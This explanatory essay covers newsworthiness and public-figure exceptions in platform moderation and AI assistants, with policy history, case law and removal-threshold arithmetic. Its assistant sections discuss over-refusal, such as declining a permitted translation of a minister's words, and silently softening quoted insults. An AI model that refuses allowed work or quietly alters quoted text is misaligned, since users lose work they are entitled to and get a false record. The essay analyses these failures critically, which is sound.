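# Public-Figure and Newsworthiness Exceptions in AI Moderation and Assistant Refusals

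## What the exceptions are and how automated systems meet them

A public-interest exception lets an online platform leave up a rule-breaking post because the public has an interest in seeing it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its version the newsworthiness allowance. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* dates the allowance to October 2016, after people worldwide criticized the company for removing "Napalm Girl", a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack. X, formerly Twitter, has a narrower exception, limited to posts by government leaders, legislators, candidates and political parties. In this context, an official is a person who holds or seeks public office, while "public figure" also includes celebrities.

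Software now makes most of the first decisions about posts. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically, according to its page *How technology detects violations*. AI assistants such as ChatGPT face a related problem when a user asks them to quote, translate, summarise or check an official's false or hateful statements.

A hypothetical case combines most of the difficulties. Shortly before an election, a government minister posts a video clip falsely announcing that voting has moved to Wednesday and insulting a religious minority. A newspaper shares the clip to report on it. A reader who does not know the minister's language then pastes the words into an AI assistant and asks for a translation.

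### How a platform handles a post

The process usually starts with a classifier, an automated system that scores how likely content is to break a rule. The classifier does not act on the score itself. Meta (2022) described a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to human reviewers.

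A threshold, the score above which the system acts, links the rule to the classifier. In a hypothetical system with scores from 0 to 1, a platform might remove everything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.70 and 0.95 to a person. If the minister's clip scores 0.97, the platform removes it without human review. If it scores 0.80, it waits in a queue for a person to review. A platform can move the threshold without changing the rule or the classifier. Meta announced a change of this sort in January 2025, saying its systems would need "a much higher degree of confidence" before taking content down (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

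Older classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have sorted into safe and unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that these classifiers don't use the written policy directly and have to infer the rule from similarities among the examples. Exceptions are hard to teach this way because the examples must record who was speaking, which violating posts stayed up, and why. Newer systems take the written policy and the post together as input, so a platform could in principle write the exception into the policy. However, they cost more to run, and OpenAI found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

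Human reviewers handle cases where the software is unsure or the stakes are high. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers who each work through a queue of posts and can pass hard cases to specialists. Cases are usually hard because they depend on context. The same slur, for example, can be an attack from one person and self-empowerment from another. In a March 2026 update, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* set out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", which goes ahead only where the new systems have consistently beaten the old ones in tests. People still make the most complex and high-impact decisions. The update's examples, which do not include newsworthiness, are final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

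At the end of this process, a platform can remove the post, show it to fewer people, add a label or screen but keep it available, or leave it alone. Meta calls the first three measures "remove, reduce and inform". Platforms often combine measures. On X, readers have to click through a notice to see an official's post, and X also limits likes, reposts and sharing and stops recommending the post.

Mistakes come in three kinds. A wrongful removal, or false positive, takes down content that breaks no rule or that an exception should have protected, such as deleting the newspaper's report. A missed violation, or false negative, leaves up content that breaks a rule because the classifier did not recognise it, as would happen if it missed the minister's insult. A wrongful exemption leaves up a post that the platform knows breaks a rule, under an exception that should not have applied.

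None of the systems described so far contains an exception. A score of 0.97 means that the minister's post very probably breaks the rule, and the score may be right. An exception applies to posts that do break a rule, and it requires weighing the public's interest in seeing the post against the harm it may do. The classifier was not built to do that. A higher threshold for officials would not do it either, because it would keep their borderline posts and still remove the blatant violations, which may be the ones voters most need to know about.

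Both companies therefore leave the weighing to people. X's enforcement team sends eligible posts for secondary review, an extra human check before a decision takes effect, and senior staff make the final choice. Meta's reviewers escalate possible cases to its policy team. The software's task is smaller but still easy to get wrong. It must recognise that a post might qualify and hold it for a person before it is automatically removed.

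### How an assistant differs

An assistant writes text for the one person who asks for it, so it has no post to take down and no audience to reduce. It can do the task, do it and add context (for instance, that voting has not moved), do part of it, or decline. A refusal is a decision not to do some or all of what the user asked. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the assistant's own rules allow.

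The contrast with platforms is imperfect because OpenAI also moderates public content. Its *Transparency & content moderation* covers forums, shared content and a public "Explore" feed, where the company removes posts and restricts sharing much as a social network does. The translation request, however, is part of a private, one-to-one conversation.

Two layers of control can affect that request. First, the developer trains the model to behave in certain ways, and may publish a model specification that describes how it should behave. Second, a filter made of separate classifiers checks what the user types and what the model writes. OpenAI uses both. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses that the specification describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) governs what people may do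 with the tools.

The model might translate the minister's words correctly, and a filter might then block the translation because the insult scores as hateful. Or the model might decline to translate them, even though the filter would have allowed it. Either way, the user gets no translation and often can't tell which layer was responsible. A published rule that allows translation is therefore good evidence of how the developer wants the model to behave, but weaker evidence of what the user will see.

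Assistants also have much less information than platforms about the speaker. A platform can check that an account belongs to a minister, but an assistant may have only pasted text and the user's word for its source. OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Anyone can attribute their own insult to a minister, so an exception that depends on who is speaking, as X's does, would be easy to abuse if a developer copied it unchanged into an assistant.

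### The official as speaker, quoted person and target

When the minister posts the clip, the minister is the speaker. People who argue about exceptions for politicians usually have this case in mind, and X wrote its exception for it. Meta can weigh the speaker's identity in its decision, but says it does not presume that anyone's speech, including a politician's, is newsworthy.

X's exception does not cover the newspaper's post of the minister's clip, because its criteria concern the account that posts, and a newspaper is not an official. The post has to be allowed under X's ordinary rules. Meta's allowance can cover content from any source. The company used it, for example, to keep up news footage of alleged police brutality in Colombia in which a slur was audible in the background.

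If a citizen replies that the minister is a liar and a bigot, any special treatment ought to help the citizen, on the ordinary democratic view that people in power should put up with harsher criticism than private individuals. X counts it in a post's favour if it addresses other officials as part of a public debate, but only when the author is also an official. This helps politicians attack each other but doesn't help the citizen.

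To tell these situations apart, software needs information about who posted, whose words the post contains and whom they are about. Detecting a minister's name is not enough. A setting that treats every post mentioning the minister as sensitive could protect the insult and delete the reply.

### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. In moderation, using a statement means asserting it, and mentioning it means quoting it to report, criticise or study it. When a newspaper quotes a minister's insult, for example, it mentions an insult that the minister used.

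Both posts contain the same words, so a system that scores words has difficulty telling them apart. The problem is worse for matching software, which looks for copies of content that the platform has already removed. Meta said in 2022 that its technology acts on a new post if it matches, or comes very close to, a known violation, and the newspaper's copy of the clip fits that description. Meta illustrated the problem with three images: a piece of health misinformation, a screenshot of it, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words made the headline true. People can tell these apart at a glance, but Meta said its technology had difficulty doing so.

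Quotation marks may not be enough to make a mention acceptable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a request for an example of propaganda calling an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why that is harmful. The approved answer quoted a sentence, marked it as propaganda and explained how it dehumanises people. The answer marked as a violation quoted the same sentence and said only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s. Both answers mentioned the sentence without asserting it, but only the approved one framed it critically. OpenAI has since replaced that edition. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the guidance around five values.

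Translation doesn't fit the distinction between use and mention well. A translator isn't asserting what the text says, so a translation is a kind of mention, but the output is often just the translated sentence, with no quotation marks or comment. A filter that checks only the output would detect a religious insult without any sign of why it is there. The 2025 edition handled this with a separate rule for text that the user supplies.

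Words can still do harm when they are only mentioned. Someone who sees the newspaper's clip and skips the headline may well turn up to vote on Wednesday. The distinction establishes who is making the claim, but the risk that viewers will believe it must be assessed separately.

### Three kinds of special treatment

Arguments about whether politicians get special treatment often conflate three arrangements that work differently: exceptions for content that breaks a rule, extra review, and exemption from fact-checking.

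Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes extra rounds of human review, meant to prevent mistakes, for posts that the company's systems have flagged. Some posts get this review because the account is on a list, which includes politicians, journalists, publishers and large advertisers. Others get it because a ranking system rates a mistake as likely or serious, based on factors such as the sensitivity of the topic and the expected reach. Reviewers apply the same rules as for everyone else, and if they confirm a violation, the post comes down. The argument for extra review is the volume of moderation decisions. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, noted that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day when the Board studied the programme. Even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes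 a day.

People can easily mistake this for an exception because a rule-breaking post by a listed user, such as a politician, stays public for a while when anyone else's would come down at once. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has decided to keep the post or has not yet reviewed it. If the post gives a false voting date, the difference may not matter much, since the post could do all its damage during a few days in the queue.

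Exemptions from fact-checking concern the truth of a statement, and most false statements break no platform rule. Outside the United States, independent fact-checkers rate posts on Meta's services. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, posts they rate false get a notice and far lower distribution. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* puts politicians' speech, along with opinion, in the category that "is not eligible to be fact-checked". A company memo quoted by Snopes (2022) extended this to photos and videos clearly labelled as the work of a politician or campaign. The advocacy group Media Matters distinguished this from the newsworthiness exemption, which it said applies only to content that violates Facebook's standards, and those standards generally leave misinformation to fact-checkers.

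Fact-checking and rule enforcement can both apply to false voting information, because it is untrue and also against the rules. X prohibits posts that mislead people about when to vote. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2020 that posts that could deprive people of their vote get no newsworthiness exemption (Axios, *Facebook to label newsworthy posts that otherwise break its rules*, 2020). An exemption from fact-checking would not prevent the minister's clip from being removed.

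The fact-checking exemption also applies in fewer places than it did, because it has an effect only where there are fact-checkers. Meta announced in 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of Community Notes, in which users supply the context. By September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes as a possible replacement in 16 Latin American countries too, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

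The three arrangements would affect the minister and the newspaper in different ways:

| Special treatment | The minister's post | The newspaper's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for content that breaks a rule | The insult alone might stay up behind a notice. The false voting date makes removal very likely. | Eligible under Meta's allowance, but not under X's exception. |
| Extra review before removal | Removal waits until people have checked. If they confirm a violation, the post comes down. | The same, if the newspaper is on the list or the ranking system picks out the post. |
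| Exemption from fact-checking | No rating, so no "false" label and no loss of reach from one. Removal is still possible. | The minister's words appear to be exempt here too. A false headline by the newspaper would not be. |

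## Arguments for and against treating officials differently

The public's interest in finding out what a minister said is different from the minister's interest in reaching a large audience without interference. Most arguments for leniency toward officials establish that people should have access to the statement. Defenders of leniency often conclude that the platform should also leave it in circulation untouched, but that needs a further argument.

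### Reasons to give officials more latitude

The most common argument for treating officials differently is that voters need to know what officials say in order to choose well, so platforms should leave officials' posts up even when they break the rules. The best-known version is in *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (Clegg, 2019). Nick Clegg, a Facebook vice president and former British deputy prime minister, announced that the company would treat politicians' speech as newsworthy content that should "as a general rule, be seen and heard". Facebook's rule had covered newsworthy posts by anyone since 2016, and the announcement added a presumption in politicians' favour, which Meta no longer makes. The company gave a similar reason for exempting politicians from fact-checking, saying that limiting their speech would leave them "less accountable for their words" (quoted in Poynter,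 2022).

Few critics deny that voters need to know these things. Jeffrey Howard, a political theorist at University College London, accepted the point in *Lies, politicians, and social media*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics. But he said that labelling a claim false hides nothing, and that if the aim is to inform voters, more information serves it. *Should Politicians Be Exempt from Fact-Checking?* (Fisher, Kira and colleagues, 2024), which Howard co-wrote, rejected all four of Meta's reasons for the exemption (free expression, the democratic process, existing scrutiny and newsworthiness). This shows that voters' need to know is no bar to labelling a politician's post, but it doesn't show that a platform may take the post down.

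Clegg also assumed that voters can judge what they see. Subramaniam Vincent, director of journalism and media ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, replied two days after the speech in *The Ethics of Facebook's Justifications to Exempt Hate and Lies by Politicians*. He argued that judging means weighing claims slowly, while feeds encourage quick, emotional clicks and people readily believe leaders they already trust. This is a fair criticism of feeds, but it applies to political posts by anyone and gives no reason to think that a company would judge better. A simpler objection applies to the false voting date, since a voter who turns up on the wrong day can't use whatever the clip taught them about the minister.

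Clegg's other main argument was that voters should settle elections and that a company nobody elected should stay out of them. A company that removes or corrects one side's statements, he argued, takes part in the contest. He compared Facebook to the people who prepare a tennis court but don't play on it, and asked whether society would accept a private company as a "self-appointed referee for everything that politicians say". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, agreed with Facebook in *"Disinformation" Can Sort Itself Out*, arguing that fact-checking politics is bound to be subjective because the hardest disputes are often about which facts matter.

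Clegg's tennis analogy is poor, because a referee doesn't play but still calls balls out. Vincent objected that democracy lacks the clear lines of tennis, but unclear lines could equally be a reason to distrust the referee. The bigger problem is that Clegg still had Facebook do a good deal of refereeing. It would act on posts that endangered people and on paid advertising. To decide what was newsworthy, it would consider whether an election was under way, whether the country was at war and whether it had a free press. Quartz's *Should Donald Trump be banned from Twitter?* pointed out that a platform that decides what is newsworthy is already a gatekeeper. The company can't avoid making judgments, but it can choose what to judge. Heritage's worry is a serious one when a claim is disputed, such as one about the effects of a tax cut, but it doesn't apply to the date of an election.

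Clegg's fallback argument was that journalists, satirists and rivals already scrutinize what politicians say. Howard found this galling from companies that had damaged newspapers' business, since people who see a post may never read the correction. Clegg also limited the claim to "a mature democracy with a free press". Where the government controls the press, the argument does not support treating ministers differently, though opposition candidates there may especially need the platform.

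X relies more on the argument that platforms should preserve officials' posts as a public record, because officials have to answer for their words and people can't easily hold them to words that have disappeared. X counts "significant documentary or accountability value" in a post's favour. In October 2019, when it was still called Twitter, the company wrote of protecting the public's right to hear from leaders and hold them to account. Unlike some of the other arguments, this one applies especially to officials, since the public has little need for a permanent record of what a private person said in a quarrel. But a platform can preserve a post without showing it to millions of people. Clegg mentioned in the same speech that Facebook was already keeping political advertisements in a public library for seven years. A similar archive could hold removed posts, though the main loss would be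 the citizens' replies to them.

There is also a legal argument that restricting an elected representative's speech requires especially good reasons, because silencing the representative partly silences the constituents they speak for. The European Court of Human Rights took this view in *Castells v. Spain* (1992). Castells, an opposition senator, had written a magazine article blaming the government for unpunished killings in the Basque Country. Spanish courts convicted him of insulting the government and refused to let him try to prove his accusations. The European Court unanimously ruled that Spain had violated his freedom of expression. It repeated in *Sanchez v. France* (2023) that interference with an opposition representative's speech "calls for the closest scrutiny".

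Judgments like these bind states, but free-speech rapporteurs from the UN and three regional organisations (the OSCE, OAS and ACHPR) want platforms to follow the same standards. Their *2021 Joint Declaration on Politicians and Public Officials and Freedom of Expression* calls on social media companies to moderate in a way that reflects the importance of open debate and to explain clearly what they may do about politicians' posts.

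However, *Castells* applies poorly to the minister because it protected a critic from the government, and the minister is part of the government. The same judgment held that people may criticise a government more harshly than a private citizen or even a politician, which helps the citizen who calls the minister a bigot. The penalties also differ, since a state can imprison a speaker while a platform can only withdraw its own service. Still, a small party with no television time might prefer a modest fine to losing its account.

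### Reasons for equal or stricter treatment

Howard argues that words can do more damage when the speaker has authority and a large audience, so if moderation rules exist to prevent damage, platforms should act against officials at least as readily as against anyone else, and perhaps sooner. The companies concede the factual premise. Clegg said that politicians could now reach people far faster and at a far greater scale, and Twitter wrote in 2019 of leaders' "outsized influence".

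The argument also has support in the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of recommendations on incitement to hatred that experts adopted in Morocco in 2012. The UN human rights office published it in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). Under the Plan, courts should consider six things before treating a statement as criminal incitement:

- the social and political context
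- the speaker's position or status, especially in the eyes of the audience
- the intent
- the content and form of the statement
- its extent, including its reach and the size of its audience
- the likelihood of harm, including how soon it might follow

A minister's position and reach would weigh heavily in the test. But the test is for criminal offences, which the Plan separates from speech that only raises concerns about tolerance and civility. The test is more useful for identifying the most dangerous violations than for deciding what a platform should do about an ordinary insult.

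The European Court of Human Rights reasoned along similar lines in *Féret v. Belgium*. Daniel Féret, a member of parliament and chairman of Belgium's National Front, was responsible for election leaflets that portrayed immigrants as criminals who wanted to exploit the benefits of living in Belgium. A Brussels court sentenced him to 250 hours of community service and barred him from standing for parliament for ten years. The European Court found no violation of his rights, by four votes to three (Voorhoof, 2009, *European Court of Human Rights: Case of Féret v. Belgium*). The majority held that it was crucial for politicians to avoid public comments that might foster intolerance, and that an election magnified the effect of racist speech. It therefore saw an election as a time for more care, whereas defenders of latitude see it as the time when voters most need to hear everything.

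The three dissenters replied that the leaflets were part of a heated election debate and called for neither violence nor any specific discriminatory act. They thought a potential effect was not enough to justify a conviction. *Bad Tendencies in the ECtHR's Hate Speech Jurisprudence* made the related argument that the Court had revived the "bad tendency" test, which American law had long ago replaced with tests that require a closer link between words and dangerous consequences.

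In *Sanchez*, the Court extended politicians' responsibility to what other people write on their pages. French courts had fined Julien Sanchez, a local councillor and election candidate, €3,000 for failing to promptly delete supporters' hateful comments about Muslims from his public Facebook page, although his own post was inoffensive. The judges accepted the conviction by thirteen votes to four and described a sliding scale on which a little-known private individual has the fewest duties, a local politician has more, and a national figure has more still. They added that courts must still consider the strong protection for political speech before relying on a politician's duties. Verfassungsblog's *Strong on Hate Speech, Too Strict on Political Debate* (2023) criticises the ruling.

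A speaker's authority can't settle the question alone, because it strengthens the arguments for both removing and keeping a post. A minister's insult to a minority is more dangerous than a stranger's, but it is also more important for voters to know about. Much depends on how the post would cause harm. People are more likely to believe a false voting date or obey a call to attack a mosque when it comes from a minister, and learning about the minister's character doesn't make up for a lost vote or a burnt building. The case for keeping the insult is stronger, because it tells voters something about a person they may re-elect. Even so, informing voters this way does much of its harm to the minority.

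One argument against exempting officials is that it is unfair, even if their speech isn't dangerous. Rules should apply equally to everyone, and an exemption lets powerful people say what the people they govern may not. Tech Policy Press' *Hear Me Out* called Meta's fact-checking exemption an "indefensible double standard". Aaron Sharockman, executive director of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, told Poynter that everyone should be open to fact-checking at any time.

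Speaker-based rules can also favour incumbents over challengers. X partly addresses this by including candidates and registered parties. But it also requires a high-profile account, which a sitting minister is more likely to have than a first-time candidate, and a movement that has not registered as a party may not be covered at all. Defenders can reply that unequal treatment is fair when there is a relevant difference, and the public does have more need to know a minister's views than a plumber's. That need justifies keeping the minister's posts available, but it doesn't justify sparing the minister a label that the plumber would get for the same post.

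Another argument for strictness is that officials have other channels. If a minister can call a press conference, speak in parliament and appear on television, the public loses little when a platform removes one post, and an exception isn't worth its risks. X's rules partly reflect this reasoning, since one of the rare grounds for keeping a post that threatens or glorifies violence is that X is "the only source of the information". But removing a post also prevents less harm if the same material will be on television anyway, and opposition candidates may not have these other channels. In *Castells*, the judges held that Castells had not lost his right to criticise by choosing a magazine, even though he could have made his accusations in the Senate without fear of punishment.

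What the public would lose therefore depends on the post, the country, and whether the platform removes the post or bans the politician. Howard supports action against individual posts that break the rules, but thinks permanent bans on politicians, including Twitter's ban on Donald Trump, are very hard to justify in a democracy.

### Middle positions

A platform can protect a post for its public value, whoever wrote it, as Facebook's 2016 rule did. The speaker's office is then evidence of how important and how dangerous the post is, not a condition for protection. A newspaper's copy of an official's clip can qualify, and so can a citizen's reply. Decisions are harder to predict than when software checks accounts against a list of officials, because reviewers must judge public value case by case and may well disagree. A list would also make it easier for a company to give the clear explanation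 that the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR rapporteurs asked for.

Alternatively, the platform can keep the statement available behind a notice, an approach Twitter introduced in 2019 as a compromise between free expression, accountability and harm. Howard's defence of fact-checking labels also applies to such notices. He sees labelling as counter-speech, a way for the platform to answer the politician without silencing anyone. When the podcast's host suggested that a politician's supporters would dismiss the label, Howard cited John Stuart Mill's point that open debate mainly helps people who are still undecided. He added that even if few people change their minds, a platform might fulfil its duty not to be complicit in a falsehood by saying that it is false.

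Howard would also show false posts to fewer people, but he noted that a platform can label them without limiting their reach. Someone who thinks it vital for voters to see a politician's falsehoods can accept labels alone. The wording of the notice also matters, because a screen saying that the minister's post broke a rule doesn't tell anyone that voting has not moved. If the post calls for violence, even a correctly worded notice may do little to help the people the post threatens.

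### Hosting, reproducing and generating a statement

The arguments about treating officials differently developed around platforms that host posts, and only some of them apply to assistants. A platform that hosts a minister's post carries the minister's own words to an audience. An assistant reproduces those words when it quotes, translates or summarises them for a user who asked, but it generates a new statement when it writes something new in the minister's voice.

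When the newspaper's reader asks for a translation, the minister has already spoken, so a refusal restricts the reader rather than the minister. For a reader who doesn't know the minister's language, it has much the same effect as removing the statement. The argument from *Castells* about protecting representatives therefore has little to do with the request. The argument about the voter's need to know applies fully, since this voter is asking for the information. The judges in *Sanchez* said that discussion of candidates during a campaign contributes to the public's right to receive information, and that right belongs to the reader.

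Clegg's argument that platforms should not referee political speech applies poorly to AI assistants. A platform can at least claim that it only provides a place for others to speak, but an assistant writes every answer it gives. If a politician falsely says that voting has moved and a reader asks an assistant whether that is true, a policy of not correcting politicians would leave the reader misinformed just when they were trying to check. The assistant would also not be a self-appointed referee, because the reader asked it to judge the claim.

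The argument that officials' words belong on the public record also implies that an assistant should quote them accurately. An assistant that softens a minister's insult without saying so gives the reader a false record of what the minister said. This may be worse than refusing, because the reader won't know that the wording was changed.

A private translation is usually less dangerous than hosting because it gives the minister only one more reader. The Rabat Plan requires intent, and distinguishes advocacy and incitement from the "mere distribution or circulation" of material. According to *European Court of Human Rights judgments on the right to freedom of expression*, the Court also allowed journalists to report on hate speech in *Jersild v. Denmark*. Courts developed these distinctions for people facing prosecution, so they support translating but don't settle the question. The reader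 could still post the translation publicly, and a developer has to set one policy for a very large number of requests.

The joint declaration advises the media to report on intolerant statements in a way that informs the public about them without promoting intolerance, and this advice would suit an assistant too. For the minister's clip, the assistant could translate every word and add a separate note that voting has not moved. The note would serve the same purpose as Howard's label without changing the translation.

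The same reasoning applies when the speaker is not a minister. A person who receives a threatening letter from a neighbour has just as good a reason to want an accurate translation. If the assistant would translate the insult regardless of who wrote it, a user gains nothing by falsely attributing it to a minister.

Suppose the user asks for three new posts in which the minister insults the same minority. The arguments for latitude all depend on an official having said something, and here the official hasn't. Voters learn nothing about the minister from invented words, and a convincing fake would corrupt the public record that X wants to preserve. The argument from authority still applies fully, because the posts would appear to carry the minister's authority. An exception for officials' statements therefore doesn't support writing new ones. Satire and fiction about the minister may still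 be acceptable, but the case for them rests on their own value.

Some requests fall between reproducing an official's words and generating new ones. A user who writes "Translate this and make it punchier" is asking for persuasive force that the minister didn't supply. A summary can exaggerate the insult by quoting only the worst line, or hide it by leaving that line out. In each case, it helps to consider what the output would add to or remove from what the official said.

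The minister's own office might also ask an assistant to draft the next insult. *Castells* protects a politician from punishment for speaking, but it doesn't entitle anyone to help writing the speech. Voters have an interest in seeing the post once the minister publishes it, but they have no such interest in an assistant helping to write it.

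## The arithmetic of wrongful removals and missed violations

A platform can compare the expected harm of removing a post with that of leaving it up to see when a speaker's authority or voters' need to know should change its decision. This comparison can't establish how much voters' knowledge is worth, but it shows when that judgment could affect the outcome.

### When removal is worth it

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule. There are three costs:

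- F is the cost of removing a post that breaks no rule.
- M is the cost of leaving a violation up.
- V is the public value lost when the platform removes a real violation.

Removing a violating post that an exception should have protected is also a wrongful removal, but its cost belongs under V.

If the platform leaves the post up, it does harm M with probability p, so the expected cost is pM. If the platform removes the post, there is a probability of 1 − p that it was innocent, at a cost of F, and a probability of p that the public loses V. Removal is therefore better when

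pM > (1 − p)F + pV

Collecting the terms in p gives p(F + M − V) > F. As long as V is smaller than M, the platform should remove the post when

p > F / (F + M − V)

If F and M are both set to 1 for illustration, the threshold for removing a post with no public value is 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.67 when V is 0.5 and to 0.91 when V is 0.9. Once V reaches M, removal is never the better choice, even if the platform is certain that the post breaks a rule.

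Public value can therefore have two effects. When V is below M, it gives the speaker more benefit of the doubt, but blatant violations are still removed. A public-interest exception is meant to protect even posts that everyone agrees are violations, and public value does this only when V is at least as large as M.

Without V, this is a standard method in machine learning, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adapts its table of costs from earlier work by Elkan. Facebook researchers Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues derived the same threshold in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), using the example of a doctor deciding whom to treat for cancer. If an untreated cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of cancer is above 20%. In their spam example, wrongly filtering a post is ten times as bad as missing spam, so the threshold is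 91%.

They also worked out how much weight a removal threshold gives to each kind of error. By their method, a platform that removed everything with an estimated probability of violation above 0.95 and left everything else alone would be treating a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a missed violation, even if the company never chose that ratio.

The formula requires a true probability, but classifier scores often aren't one. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap moderation model on 142,658 online comments that people had already rated. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. Adjusting the scores to match the raters reduced the error but did not remove it. The share of raters who call a comment toxic isn't quite a probability either. If half of them call a minister's joke hateful, they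 may disagree about what counts as hate, and better software won't resolve that.

*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), an early study, also found a gap between theory and practice. The threshold that minimized weighted errors on real data was consistently higher than the one the formula gave. When a wrongful flag counted more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold was 1, which made the classifier useless. A platform should therefore use the formula as a starting point and test the threshold on its own posts.

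### What an official's reach and authority change

Suppose a minister has a thousand times as many readers as a private person, and this multiplies F, M and V by a thousand. The multiplier cancels out and the threshold stays the same, so reach alone is no reason to be more lenient or more strict. But each mistake is a thousand times as harmful, which is a good reason to give officials' posts extra review, though not to make an exception for them.

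The threshold moves only if the costs grow at different rates. Howard's argument that people are more likely to act on a minister's words raises M, while the argument about what voters need to know raises V. With illustrative costs, the results might look like this:

| Post | F | M | V | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's insult | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same insult with 1,000 times the reach | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
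| A minister's insult | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A minister's false voting date | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.26 |

The same official gets more latitude for one post than for another, so a single threshold for all officials would be wrong for at least one of those posts.

The best threshold doesn't depend on how often officials break the rules. Bakalar and colleagues showed that if errors are equally harmful for two groups, the same threshold minimises the harm for both, even if one group posts far more violations. Someone who wants a different threshold for ministers has to argue that mistakes about their posts do a different amount of harm. That argument isn't purely technical, because a wrongful removal mainly hurts the speaker, while a missed violation hurts the people who see the post or are attacked by it.

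Companies may also misjudge F if they estimate it from complaints. When a company wrongly removes a minister's post, the minister can call a press conference instead of just filling in a form, as an ordinary citizen would. The loss of the minister's post will look more serious partly because the company hears more about it.

### Adding a notice

A notice gives the platform a third choice. Suppose, for illustration, that a notice on an innocent post costs 0.2F, because it puts off readers and embarrasses the speaker. On a violating post it leaves 0.4M of the harm, and the public can still read the statement, so none of V is lost. With F = M = 1 and V = 0, the expected costs are:

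| Probability of a violation | Leave alone | Notice | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.10** | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.28** | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.38 | **0.10** |

The expected loss from a notice is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.2 + 0.2p. This is less than p, the expected loss from leaving the post alone, when p is above 0.25. It is less than 1 − p, the expected loss from removal, when p is below 0.67. A notice is therefore the best choice when p is between 0.25 and 0.67.

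If V rises to 0.5, the notice is better than removal at every probability. Even when a post certainly violates the rules, removing it loses 0.5 in public value, while a notice leaves only 0.4 in harm. Without notices, a clear violation should stay up only if its public value outweighs all the harm it does, but with them, its value has to outweigh only the harm that remains behind the notice. This makes it much easier to justify keeping the minister's insult available, but harder to justify leaving it up without a notice.

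The false voting date is different because a notice that doesn't give the correct date may prevent very little harm. If the notice leaves harm of 0.9M and the other illustrative values are as in the table, it is better than doing nothing only when p is above 0.67 and better than removal only when p is below 0.47. No probability satisfies both conditions, so the platform should never choose this notice.

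### Rare violations and secondary review

Even a good classifier can make more wrong flags than right ones if violations are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other posts. It flags 900 of the 1,000 violations and 1,980 of the 99,000 innocent posts, so only about 31% of the flagged posts are violations.

If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, it makes 1,980 wrongful removals and misses 100 violations. With F = M = 1 and V = 0, the total loss is 2,080, compared with 1,000 for doing nothing. Putting notices on the flagged posts instead would reduce the total to 856, using the first set of loss values for notices, because a flagged post has a 31% chance of being a violation, which is in the range where a notice is best.

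Now suppose people check each flag before removal, and that they clear 90% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones:

| Illustrative outcome | Automatic removal | After secondary review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 900 | 810 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,980 | 198 |
| Missed violations | 100 | 190 |
| Total cost if F = M = 1 and V = 0 | 2,080 | 388 |

Review prevents 1,782 wrongful removals but adds 90 missed violations. Leaving aside delay and reviewers' pay, review is worth doing unless a missed violation is more than 19.8 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Reviewers have to check 2,880 posts, so the platform benefits overall if each check costs less than about 0.59F.

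The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 0.2% of a group's posts broke the rules, the same classifier with the same removal threshold would make 180 correct flags and 1,996 wrong ones, and the correct share would drop from 31% to 8%.

Platforms can't have people review every post, so they must choose which ones to send. Yadav compared the expected losses from leaving a post up and removing it with the fixed cost of human review. The posts most worth reviewing were those for which even the better automatic choice had a high expected loss. These were often not the posts on which raters disagreed most, so a platform that wants people to judge contested satire needs a different signal from one that wants to avoid serious mistakes.

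Neither signal will reliably find posts that deserve an exception. Suppose a minister's post certainly breaks a rule and M = 1. There is an 80% chance that the post has no public value and a 20% chance that V = 2. Removing it automatically has an expected loss of 0.4, and leaving it up has a loss of 1. A reviewer who can tell whether the post has public value will keep it only if it does, which lowers the expected loss to 0.2. Review is useful here even though the post certainly breaks a rule, because its public value is uncertain.

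### Delay and impersonation

Review takes time, and a post does most of its damage early. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook posts by American news sources around the Capitol riot of January 2021. Ninety percent of the engagement came within 30 hours of posting. Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the riot, which disrupted less than 1% of their predicted future engagement.

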